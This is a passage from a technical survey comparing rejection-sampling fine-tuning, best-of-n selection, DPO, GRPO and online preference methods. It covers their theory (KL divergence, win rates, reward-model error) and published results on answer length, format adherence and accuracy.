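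A check also doesn't give RFT the lasting pressure that DPO gets from fixed pairs. The push towards the answer line still shrinks to 0.01 when the line's probability reaches 99%. That may be acceptable for a chat assistant, but it's a problem for a system that passes millions of answers to another program. The check would miss errors that arise during training, like the running on in Chaudhry's first RFT runs, unless developers sampled again from the trained model. Even then, it would only discard the faulty answers, while GRPO would train against them.

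The check can reject correct answers because of their format. Chaudhry at first required an exact answer line, which ruled out harmless variations such as putting the line in bold. Among 49,600 sampled answers, this rule marked 3,326 correct ones as wrong. Of the problems classified as hard under the rule, 23.6% had correct answers that were rejected for their format. RFT with such a rule would lose many good training examples, while GRPO would lower the probability of their reasoning as well as their formatting.

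## The case that the method is a sound baseline

Defenders of RFT argue that best-of-n sampling, whose output distribution RFT tries to copy, improves answers almost as much as any method could for a given departure from the starting model. If an RFT model is verbose or badly formatted, they would look for the cause in the score, the number of samples, or a training step that copied the selected answers poorly.

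### How far selection can move a model

Rank all the answers that the starting model $\pi_0$ might give to a prompt by score, and let $u$ be the fraction that score no higher than answer $y$. An answer at the 90th percentile has $u = 0.9$. For $y$ to win among $n$ samples, the other $n-1$ must all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ samples could be the winner, so

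$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = n\,u^{n-1}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Selection can therefore make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor $n u^{n-1}$ over the winners. A winner's $u$ is the largest of $n$ uniform draws, and its logarithm averages $-1/n$, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_0\big) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The result is 0.19 nats for two samples, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64.

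This derivation assumes that no two samples are identical. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the true divergence never exceeds the formula's value and can be much smaller. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, and one scores higher. With many samples, best-of-n almost always returns the better answer, and the divergence levels off at $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already overstates the divergence at about 20 samples. It is accurate for long, open-ended answers, where exact repeats are rare.

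### The most wins per nat

In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) asked how good this exchange is. They measured improvement by win rate, the probability that a policy's answer scores higher than an answer from the starting model. For best-of-n, the win rate is $n/(n+1)$. If we draw $n+1$ answers from the starting model and give $n$ to best-of-n and one to its opponent, the opponent wins only if its answer is the best of all, which has probability $1/(n+1)$. Ties can lower the win rate, so Beirami and colleagues treat $n/(n+1)$ as an upper bound.

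An answer's chance of beating an ordinary one is $u$, so maximizing win rate at a fixed KL divergence is the usual KL-penalized objective with $u$ as the reward. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential, here $e^{cu}$, where $c$ sets how far the policy moves. Best-of-n multiplies it by $n u^{n-1}$ instead. Both factors concentrate probability near the top of the ranking, and Gui and colleagues' formulas give almost identical win rates at the same KL divergence.

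| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the ideal PPO or DPO policy had a higher average reward than best-of-16 at the same KL divergence (1.92 standard deviations above the start, against 1.77). That policy raises its average by making extremely high scores more common, but a win counts the same whatever the margin, so it would win only 91.2% of comparisons, fewer than best-of-16. Best-of-n is the better choice only if the ranking of answers matters more than the size of the scores. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate would be the wrong measure for rewards with a meaningful scale.

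The selection rule also affects how much the win rate rises per nat of KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues analyzed a rule that keeps sampling until an answer reaches a fixed score. At 1.84 nats, its answers win 92.0% of comparisons, about two points less than best-of-16. RFT variants that keep every answer above a threshold train toward the same distribution, so they also gain slightly less win rate per nat. However, Beirami and colleagues note that sampling up to a threshold raises the reward more for a given amount of computation.

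### When the score is wrong

The same score selects the answers and judges the wins in these results. If that score favors padding, best-of-n will favor padded answers and still rate as nearly optimal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) therefore examines the win rate under true preferences, which the reward model only approximates.

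They define the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ as how often it disagrees with the true preference between two ordinary answers from the starting model. They then compare best-of-n with any other policy $\pi^*$ that a developer might hope to match. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n's true win rate falls short of that policy's by at most

$$n\,\varepsilon \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

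The first term grows with $n$, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. The second term measures the part of $\pi^*$ that the method can't reach, which is the probability $\pi^*$ gives to answers in excess of $M$ times the starting model's probability for them. This term shrinks as $n$ grows. Sriraman and Block prove that if developers choose $n$ well, no other method that only samples and scores answers can improve on this guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor.

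An earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues found best-of-n suboptimal, but it used the average true reward. A few answers with extreme rewards can change that average a great deal while hardly affecting a win rate.

Choosing $n$ well is a hard condition to meet. In the earlier invented example of overoptimization, 1% of answers were padded and outscored all the others. If every padded answer has a true quality exactly one standard deviation below average, the reward model ranks 98.3% of pairs correctly. Even so, selecting from 256 samples produced worse answers than choosing at random.

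Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws $N$ answers and returns a random one from the top $N/M$. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as $N$ grows. With 256 samples and $M = 16$, the variant would pick from the top 16, and padded answers would make up about 16% of the selected answers instead of 92%. The variant limits the effect of rare answers with inflated scores, but if the reward model gives every answer a bonus in proportion to its length, the top 16 will still be longer than average.

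### Copying the winners

The optimality results describe best-of-n, while RFT trains a model to imitate it. The loss is right in principle, because with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the policy that minimizes it on winners is exactly $\pi^{(n)}$. But Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement over the starting model when they fine-tuned on the best of eight samples. They attribute this to inefficient use of data, since the method discards every answer but the winner.

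The small size of the training signal helps explain this. On new winning answers, a perfect copy of best-of-8 would have a lower average loss than the starting model by the KL divergence between them, which is 1.20 nats per answer. If a typical answer has 100 tokens with a loss of 1 nat each, that is only 1.2% of the total. The rest of the loss reflects which of many possible wordings the model sampled, so a model can lower its training loss by memorizing those wordings and still learn little about what made an answer win.

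The factor $n u^{n-1}$ also shows that best-of-n differs most from the starting model on poor answers. Its logarithm averages 1.20 for the best of eight answers and −16.9 for the worst. To copy best-of-8, a model must therefore make good answers moderately more likely and poor ones far less likely. Plain fine-tuning can make poor answers less likely only indirectly.

BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues propose, trains on both the best answer $y_w$ and the worst answer $y_l$:

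$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)} - g_n\right]^2$$

The first term is RFT's loss. The second comes from IPO, a relative of DPO that moves the gap between winner and loser towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. The target is the average gap under best-of-n, $g_n = (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} 1/k$, which is 18.15 nats for eight samples, so developers don't have to tune the strength of a KL penalty. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.005 so that the two terms would contribute about equally.

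The second term, which trains on pairs of answers, can make both answers in a pair less likely, as DPO can. When Gui and colleagues trained with that term alone, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. In their experiment, adding the first term, which trains the model to imitate the winning answers, kept those answers likely and prevented the verbosity.

Two other methods change how they measure the distance between the model and its target. Plain fine-tuning minimizes the forward divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \| \pi_\theta)$, which is large when the model rarely gives answers that best-of-n would return. The backward divergence is large when the model gives answers that best-of-n would almost never return. Substituting the formula for $\pi^{(n)}$ gives

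$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^{(n)}\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\big) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\log u] - \log n$$

Minimizing this objective is ordinary KL-penalized reinforcement learning with $\log u$ as the reward. The reward is −4.6 for an answer at the 1st percentile, −0.7 at the median, and 0 at most, so a terrible answer loses much more relative to the median than an excellent one gains.

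*BOND* (2024) minimizes a weighted sum of the forward and backward divergences, known as a Jeffreys divergence. In tests with $n$ = 4 and 16, training with equal weights brought the model closer to best-of-n on both divergences than training on either one alone. It also raised the model's rewards much more than training on the forward divergence alone.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), Amini, Vieira and colleagues based their method on variational inference, a statistical technique that fits a manageable distribution to an intractable one. They tested it on summarization and on generating text with specified properties. Best-of-n sampling was the most effective method on these tasks. Their trained model came closest to it and outperformed models trained with the standard KL-penalized objective.

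These methods support best-of-n as a target, but they support plain RFT less strongly because each adds something RFT lacks. BoNBoN trains on losing samples, and estimating the backward divergence requires fresh samples from the current model.

### Length and other side effects

Gui and colleagues tested whether imitating best-of-n more closely would also reduce side effects. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on single-turn conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and on summarizing Reddit posts. A reward model based on DeBERTa stood in for true preferences, so the selection score and the evaluation agreed perfectly. They also trained models with DPO and IPO at several penalty strengths, both on the original preference pairs and on the same best and worst of eight samples that BoNBoN used.

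BoNBoN had the best balance of win rate against changes in length and KL divergence. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates, but only with large side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of answers. When three models that each won about 85% of comparisons were asked to list all dirty words, BoNBoN declined in 7 words, DPO in 29 and IPO in 55. But shorter answers weren't always better. Asked whether the world is flat or round, BoNBoN answered that it is flat "to a great extent", though scientists no longer consider this a fact.

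Plain fine-tuning on the winners did much worse than BoNBoN because it changed the model too little. A model whose win rate barely improves has learned little of what distinguishes winners from other answers, and that presumably includes any extra length. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a single round of imitation exaggerates the winners' style.

Best-of-8 sampling itself barely changed the length of answers in the conversation task. Gui and colleagues say their theory predicts this, but the theory is about win rate and KL divergence, not length. The earlier length formula implies that the reward model had little tendency to score longer answers higher on these prompts, unlike the WebGPT reward model that Singhal and colleagues studied.

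### Results in practice

In an early success for selection, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum using a text-based web browser. The best system was first trained to imitate human demonstrations, and a reward model then selected among several of its sampled answers. Human raters preferred the selected answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. This selection took place each time the system answered a question, so the result supports best-of-n at inference rather than fine-tuning on the selected answers.

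The best recent evidence for training only on accepted answers comes from Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct on Numina-Math, which has about 860,000 mathematics problems, and used a verifier to provide the reward. At each iteration, the current model generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT trained only on the correct answers, while GRPO used both correct and incorrect ones.

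The researchers also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's clipping and weights each token's update by how much the token's probability has changed since sampling. The weighting helped when combined with clipping, but without clipping the method did worse than ordinary RAFT.

The next table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks, Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench. Each model generated 16 answers per problem at a temperature of 1, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

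| Method | Qwen 7B | LLaMA 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | not reported |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's improvement on the Qwen model and 95% on the LLaMA model, while ordinary RAFT achieved 88% and 84%. The researchers tuned every method, but the DPO results came from a separate codebase, so that comparison is less controlled. Chaudhry found a much larger gap between GRPO and RFT, but its RFT used a fixed set of samples, while RAFT drew new ones at every iteration. Stale samples may explain part of the difference.

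Xiong and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a loss of variety. On their account, training on rejected answers helps mainly by keeping the model's answers varied. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed at around 100 iterations and then fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, dropped much faster than GRPO's. A model with low entropy keeps writing similar solutions, so there is less variety to select from. When the researchers loosened the clipping on the LLaMA model to allow larger increases in probability, its entropy held up better and RAFT++ improved more in later training.

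Training on wrong answers could also do harm. On the LLaMA model, REINFORCE, which gave wrong answers a reward of −1, scored lower than ordinary RAFT. Leaving out problems where all four answers were wrong improved its training reward more than any other single change. GRPO ignores these problems automatically, since all four advantages are zero. A version of REINFORCE that excluded problems whose answers were all wrong or all correct matched GRPO, scoring 56.4% on the Qwen model and 28.5% on the LLaMA model. Wrong answers therefore seem useful mostly when there is a correct one to compare them with.

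Selecting from a fixed number of samples is still weak on hard problems. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) argues that this usual procedure too coarsely approximates true rejection sampling, which would continue until it accepted an answer. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, that takes 100 attempts on average, so a sound implementation would draw more samples for hard problems.

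The mathematics results don't show whether the method causes verbosity or format errors, because the researchers measured accuracy. RAFT can't have made severe format errors common, since a model that put its result in the wrong place or ran past the token limit would have lost accuracy. But solutions could have become wordier without affecting the scores. The loss of variety might make wordiness harder to correct, because selection can't favor concise answers that the model no longer writes.

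### Spending the KL budget on length

Beirami and colleagues value a low KL divergence because it suggests that the model has kept its original abilities. However, the bound on this divergence doesn't rule out side effects such as verbosity, because it holds for any score. Beirami and colleagues demonstrate this with a score that favors the shortest answer, and the bound also holds for one that favors the longest.

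In the earlier example, answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 80. Choosing the longest of 16 raises the average to about 341 tokens, and the divergence is still at most 1.84 nats. All of that divergence comes from favoring length, because the rule has no preference among answers of the same length. The chosen answers would be longer than an ordinary answer 94% of the time, which by the optimality result is close to the highest rate possible at that divergence.

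If lengths are normally distributed, no method can raise their average by more than $\sigma_L\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence. The table compares this limit with the number of tokens that best-of-n adds.

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Choosing by reward (correlation 0.5) | Choosing by length | Most that any method could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 23 | 45 | 50 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 57 | 114 | 124 |
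| 16 | 1.84 | 71 | 141 | 153 |

A shift of just 0.19 nats is enough to make answers 25% longer. When the reward has a correlation of 0.5 with length, only about 0.40 of the 1.84 nats comes from the change in the distribution of lengths, but that change still adds 71 tokens.

Format errors can use up the budget in the same way. Suppose that 5% of answers omit a required final line and that those answers always score higher than the rest. If we keep the best of every 16 samples, 56% of the kept answers will lack the line. That change accounts for about 1.0 nats, well within the limit.

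Gui and colleagues ran into this problem with their trained models, whose answers differed greatly in length even though the estimated KL divergence did not reflect those differences. They see it as an advantage of best-of-n that developers set its divergence by choosing $n$ and never have to estimate it. Choosing $n$ reliably controls how far the target moves from the starting model, but the score determines how it changes. Developers who compare RFT with another method at equal KL divergence therefore still have to measure length and format adherence separately.

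## Whether online preference methods do better with the same reward

With the same reward, online methods usually improve answers more than methods that train on a fixed set of samples. Whether they produce more concise or better-formatted answers than RFT is much less clear. Several lengthen answers, and in one medical comparison the online method quadrupled answer length and produced less appropriate answers than fine-tuning on selected answers did.

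No published experiment also appears to show RFT producing long, irrelevant lists when online DPO, trained with the same reward, does not. The belief that online DPO avoids this fault therefore rests on indirect evidence and on reasoning about how the methods work.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

RFT and online DPO should start from the same model and use the same prompts, reward signal and number of scored answers. RFT gets one training example from sixteen answers to a prompt. Online DPO could form eight pairs from the same number of answers, but it has to sample them at different points in training so that each pair comes from the latest model.

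The winners should also come from the same source. Pan and colleagues showed that when online DPO takes its winners from a stronger model, it is close to supervised training on those winners, so the comparison mostly measures how good that model is. They conclude that collecting data online may bring little benefit when the winners are poor.

Each method also needs a comparable search for good settings, which Chaudhry's comparison of RFT and GRPO lacked.

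Researchers then have to decide when to compare the two models. One choice is to compare them at the same average reward. Suppose that training reweights the starting model's answers by some function of their scores and changes nothing else, as best-of-n and the ideal PPO and DPO policies do. If expected length rises linearly with reward, the average length after training is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[L] = \mu_L + \rho\,\sigma_L\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

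The method affects this length only through the average reward it reaches. In the earlier example, answers averaged 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 80, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.5. Any such method that raises the reward by 1.5 standard deviations then produces answers averaging 260 tokens. If RFT reached that reward with 300 tokens and online DPO with 260, the extra 40 tokens would have to come from the way RFT trains the model, because the reward could not explain them.

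Comparing the models after a fixed number of steps can mislead. If online DPO has raised the reward by 2.5 standard deviations and RFT by only 1, the formula gives 300 tokens for online DPO and 240 for RFT. Online DPO would look more verbose even though the same formula relates length to reward for both methods.

Researchers can instead compare models at the same KL divergence to see how much each method gains for the same departure from the starting model. Even ideal policies would then differ slightly in length, as DPO and best-of-16 did in the earlier example.

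Most published comparisons train each model with its method's own recipe and compare the final models, so a difference in output length could come from the method or from how far training went.

### Length-controlled win rates

Many comparisons report a win rate, the share of the trained model's answers that a judge model, often a version of GPT-4, picks over a baseline's. These judges tend to pick longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by padding its answers. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if both answers were the same length.

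A simplified version of the calculation models the judge's choice as

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + \lambda\Delta)$$

Here $q$ is the model's advantage in everything except length, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is, in standard deviations, and $\lambda$ is the judge's sensitivity to length. Researchers estimate $q$ and $\lambda$ from many judged comparisons and calculate the win rate with $\Delta$ set to zero. The next table uses invented values, with $\lambda$ at 0.6.

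| Model | $q$ | $\Delta$ | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality as the baseline, but longer | 0 | 1 | 65% | 50% |
| Better than the baseline, same length | 0.3 | 0 | 57% | 57% |

The padded model ranks first by raw win rate, but controlling for length puts the better model first. AlpacaEval 2.0 applies a correction of this kind, published by Dubois and colleagues in 2024, which also accounts for each instruction's difficulty.

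A model can have a high length-controlled win rate and still write long answers. In the formula, padding changes $\Delta$ but not $q$, so a model could double its padding and keep the same score. Researchers who want to compare verbosity therefore still have to report lengths. The correction also doesn't remove any preference for bold text or lists that is separate from length. If the extra length contains information the user wanted, the correction may remove some credit the model deserved.

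### Results from 2023 and 2024

Early comparisons favored online methods, though not consistently. In AlpacaFarm, a 2023 framework that used language models as simulated raters, PPO did better than best-of-n sampling and expert iteration, which is a form of RFT. In 2024, Guo and colleagues reported that human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO. Both versions train on rejected responses as well as preferred ones, so that result reflects the use of fresh samples and doesn't show how training only on preferred responses compares.

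In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) compared RFT and PPO with the same reward models. They trained Llama-2-7B on 9,000 high-quality conversations, then on prompts from either Anthropic's helpfulness conversations or WebGPT. For RFT, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. They also ran offline DPO on the same samples, with the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser.

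Each cell in the next table gives the MT-Bench score, then the raw AlpacaEval win rate against an older OpenAI model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10. The broad reward model was trained on several preference datasets, and the narrow one was trained on WebGPT alone.

| Prompts and reward model | Before | RFT | PPO | DPO, best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
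| Conversations, broad | 5.12, 60.2% | 4.84, 60.2% | 5.22, 69.2% | 5.34, 72.5% |
| WebGPT, narrow | 5.12, 60.2% | 5.15, 68.2% | 4.95, 65.2% | 5.24, 69.2% |
| WebGPT, broad | 5.12, 60.2% | 5.23, 71.0% | 5.11, 69.8% | not reported |

PPO did better than RFT on the conversation prompts and worse on the WebGPT prompts. The AlpacaEval test had only 300 questions, so each win rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If the errors are independent, PPO's nine-point lead on conversations is 2.3 standard errors of the difference, while RFT's three-point lead on WebGPT with the narrow reward model is less than one.

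The type of prompt may explain part of the reversal. WebGPT prompts contain a single question, and PPO did poorly on the second turn of MT-Bench after training on them. With the narrow reward model, PPO scored 4.26 on that turn, compared with 4.63 for RFT and 4.54 for the starting model.

DPO trained on the best and worst answers, while RFT trained on only the same best answers. DPO beat RFT in both direct comparisons, by 12.3 points on AlpacaEval in one and 1.0 point in the other. Training on the worst answers probably doesn't explain all of the larger gap. On conversations, RFT lowered the starting model's MT-Bench score, and Khaki and colleagues suspect that overfitting contributed.

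The paper's own method, also called RS-DPO, compares all 120 possible pairs of the 16 answers and keeps those with a large enough gap in reward. At the middle threshold, it kept about three pairs per conversation prompt and scored 5.49 on MT-Bench and 74.2% on AlpacaEval. This method draws all its samples before training, so learning from the lower-reward answer in each pair was enough to beat both RFT and PPO without sampling online.

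Khaki and colleagues don't report average answer lengths, and the versions of the two benchmarks they used don't correct for length, so some of the gains could come from longer answers.

*Tülu 3* reports only minimal gains from rejection sampling for the computation it required. The researchers also tried online DPO, using a trained reward model to choose the winners. They started from a model that had already been through DPO and trained it on 200,000 sampled episodes of mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K improved little or not at all, and accuracy on MATH fell. They varied the sampling temperature and the strength of the KL penalty, so a single poor setting is unlikely to explain these results.

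### The closest published example of the list failure

The appendix to *RS-DPO* has the closest thing to a direct example of RFT producing loosely relevant lists. One prompt asked for the five most common causes of stress. The starting model gave five numbered causes and a short closing remark, and PPO did the same in about 50 words. The RFT answer was unnumbered and ran to about 90 words. It named four common causes, then added personal problems, life changes and a person's environment, with several examples of each. It covered more causes than the user asked for and didn't identify the five most common.

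Another prompt was a riddle about coloured houses that asks where the White House is. The RFT model gave the correct location but also identified the other houses in the riddle as a guest house and two Department of Agriculture buildings. It gave street addresses and described each building's purpose. The starting model had made similar but briefer identifications, so RFT seems to have expanded a habit the model already had.

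These examples are weak evidence for a difference between the methods. Khaki and colleagues describe them as cherry-picked, and only two include an RFT answer. PPO's answer to the riddle was also a list, with eleven sentences that begin "It is the building with", and it never gave the location. Khaki and colleagues didn't train a model with online DPO, so the examples can't show whether it would have avoided either fault.

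The examples fit the earlier calculations, in which selection favors extra items whenever they raise the reward. But a preference method with the same reward model would often choose the same preferred responses, so it might not have discouraged the extra causes either.

### How much fresh samples add

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta's FAIR laboratory, gives clearer evidence on fresh samples. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the model that generated the answers to the latest parameters. They never updated it in offline DPO, updated it after every training step in online DPO, and updated it after every 5, 10 or 100 steps in semi-online DPO. They also trained models with online GRPO.

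For general requests, they used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and scored the answers with a reward model called Athene-RM-8B. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring answer as the loser. For mathematics, they trained separate models with a verifier that checked the final result. The AlpacaEval figures below are length-controlled win rates.

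| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 50.4 | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3 | 58.1% |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on each benchmark. Both had the same kind of negative signal, so fresh samples probably account for the rest. Sampling after every step was often unnecessary. On Math500, refreshing the generating model every 100 steps gave 58.9%, about the same as online DPO.

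The researchers didn't test RFT, but this finding is relevant to it because RFT can also use fresh samples. If RFT benefits from them as much as DPO did, comparing online DPO with a single round of RFT would greatly overstate the value of learning from rejected responses. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT with regular resampling came close to GRPO in mathematics, which supports this possibility.

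Lanchantin and colleagues also tested a loss that combined online DPO with RFT's loss on the winners. In mathematics, the added term improved neither the reward nor the variety of the model's answers. They explain that the winners' probabilities weren't falling much without it, so it had little to correct.

In the runs with the reward model, answers generally grew longer during online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's preference for length. To correct for it, they chose the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the highest reward after normalizing for length, and the table shows results for these checkpoints. A developer who kept the last checkpoint instead might have gotten a wordier model.

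Online DPO could also shorten answers. Early in training on mathematics problems, short answers were more likely to be correct than long ones. In some unstable runs, the model learned to write excessively short answers, and its reward on held-out problems fell. These runs kept the reference model fixed, while stable runs updated it along with the generating model and lengthened answers gradually. Sampling fresh answers and training against rejected ones therefore didn't ensure that answers were neither too long nor too short.

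As a side effect, online DPO on general requests lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. The test prompt asked for the result in a fixed closing sentence, so worse reasoning and missing results could both have contributed, but the researchers don't report format adherence separately. *Tülu 3* also found that online DPO with a learned reward model could reduce mathematical accuracy. With a verifier as the reward, online DPO raised accuracy by 11.3 points, which suggests that the choice of reward mattered more than whether the method was online.

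### Instruction-following after training on a narrow task

Researchers sometimes cite work on recommendation systems as evidence that supervised training damages format adherence more than online reinforcement learning does. *Rec-R1* (Lin, Wang and Qian, 2025) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite product searches. The reward measured how highly a search engine ranked the relevant products for each rewritten query. The paper compared GRPO with supervised training on queries that GPT-4o had rewritten.

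On the IFEval test of format adherence, supervised training lowered the model's score by more than 27 points, while GRPO maintained or improved it. GRPO also produced better search queries. For video games, a keyword search engine scored 19.6 with queries from the starting model, 26.1 with queries from GPT-4o and 33.9 with queries from the GRPO model.

The comparison changes the training data as well as the training method. GPT-4o wrote the supervised examples, and nobody selected them using the search reward. They may have been very different from what the Qwen model would normally write. RFT trains on the model's own answers, so it should disturb other abilities less than copying another model does, but the result from Lin and colleagues doesn't test this.

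They also argue for GRPO by saying that supervised training can at best match the policy that generated its examples. For RFT, that limit is the performance of best-of-n sampling, which can be far above the starting model's.

DPO can repair formatting without online samples. *Holistic Capability Preservation* (2025) describes a small reasoning model that sometimes left out one of the two tags around its reasoning and repeated itself. The researchers added 3,000 human-curated preference pairs to 20,000 others. After running DPO on all of them, they reported that formatting in particular improved, but they didn't compare this with supervised training on the preferred responses from the 3,000 pairs.

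For those 20,000 other pairs, the researchers chose some of the losers by rules, including one that favored longer outputs from the supervised model. That rule penalizes length, in addition to whatever quality judgment chose the winners. If DPO then gives shorter answers than RFT with an ordinary reward model, the length penalty could be the cause. A fair comparison would apply the same penalty when selecting answers for RFT.

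### Selecting with rubrics and reinforcing with rubrics

Two recent projects used the same family of rubrics for both fine-tuning on selected answers and online reinforcement learning. They used GRPO and its variants rather than online DPO, but these methods also train on fresh samples and make lower-scoring answers less likely.

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a set of about 110,000 prompts, each with a detailed rubric. Language models check the content criteria, and programs check requirements such as format and word count. For fine-tuning, several models answered each prompt, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest rubric score if it passed a threshold. For reinforcement learning, they used the rubric score as the reward in DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They started from Qwen3 base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions.

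| Model and benchmark | Base | Selected answers | Reinforcement learning | Both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, IFEval | 34.9 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 91.4 |
| 4B, IFBench | 13.5 | 20.4 | 29.3 | 45.9 |
| 4B, HealthBench | 0.1 | 39.4 | 60.3 | 65.1 |
| 14B, IFEval | 49.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| 14B, IFBench | 16.4 | 21.4 | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| 14B, HealthBench | 22.8 | 44.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| 14B, creative writing | 36.0 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 70.4 |

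IFBench, like IFEval, tests whether answers satisfy explicit constraints, and HealthBench grades medical answers against rubrics. Reinforcement learning did better on nearly every benchmark, including IFEval and IFBench. At both model sizes, fine-tuning on selected answers gained about 85% as much as reinforcement learning on IFEval, but only 44% and 24% as much on IFBench.

However, the two methods weren't compared under equal conditions. Fine-tuning used answers selected from several other models, while reinforcement learning used the trained model's own answers. Fine-tuning also used one set of 30,000 examples for all subjects, while the researchers ran reinforcement learning separately for each subject. The larger gap on IFBench could therefore come from more practice with constraints as well as from the method.

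Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave the best result in every row. Meta used the same order when it ran PPO after rejection sampling. These results support fine-tuning on selected answers before reinforcement learning when a developer can do both. Li and colleagues compare scores rather than answer lengths, so their main results don't show which method produced more verbose answers.

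*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reaches a much less favorable conclusion about reinforcement learning with rubrics, which produced wordier answers than fine-tuning did. The study compared two ways of training Qwen3 models that could already follow instructions. One was GRPO, with the weighted share of satisfied criteria as the reward. The other was fine-tuning on answers released with *RubricHub*, each of which had the best rubric score among six candidates.

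They measured coverage, the weighted share of each question's HealthBench criteria that an answer met. They also measured what they call appropriateness, using criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. One such criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Model and measure | Before training | Selected answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
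| 4B, coverage | 26.1 | 35.1 | 31.9 |
| 4B, appropriateness | 54.1 | 66.3 | 26.0 |
| 8B, coverage | 31.4 | 40.4 | 36.4 |
| 8B, appropriateness | 62.5 | 75.6 | 29.5 |
| 8B, Arena-Hard | 19.1 | 30.6 | 24.8 |
| 8B, GPQA-Diamond | 42.9 | 31.0 | 49.8 |

Fine-tuning on selected answers improved both the coverage and the appropriateness of medical answers, while GRPO improved coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. With the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO also lengthened medical answers from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the GRPO model replied with 10,890 characters and, according to the judge, met neither of the two physician criteria for that case.

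Length alone doesn't explain the low appropriateness. A GRPO run with the maximum answer length halved produced answers of about 6,800 characters and scored 27.1, hardly better than the unrestricted run.

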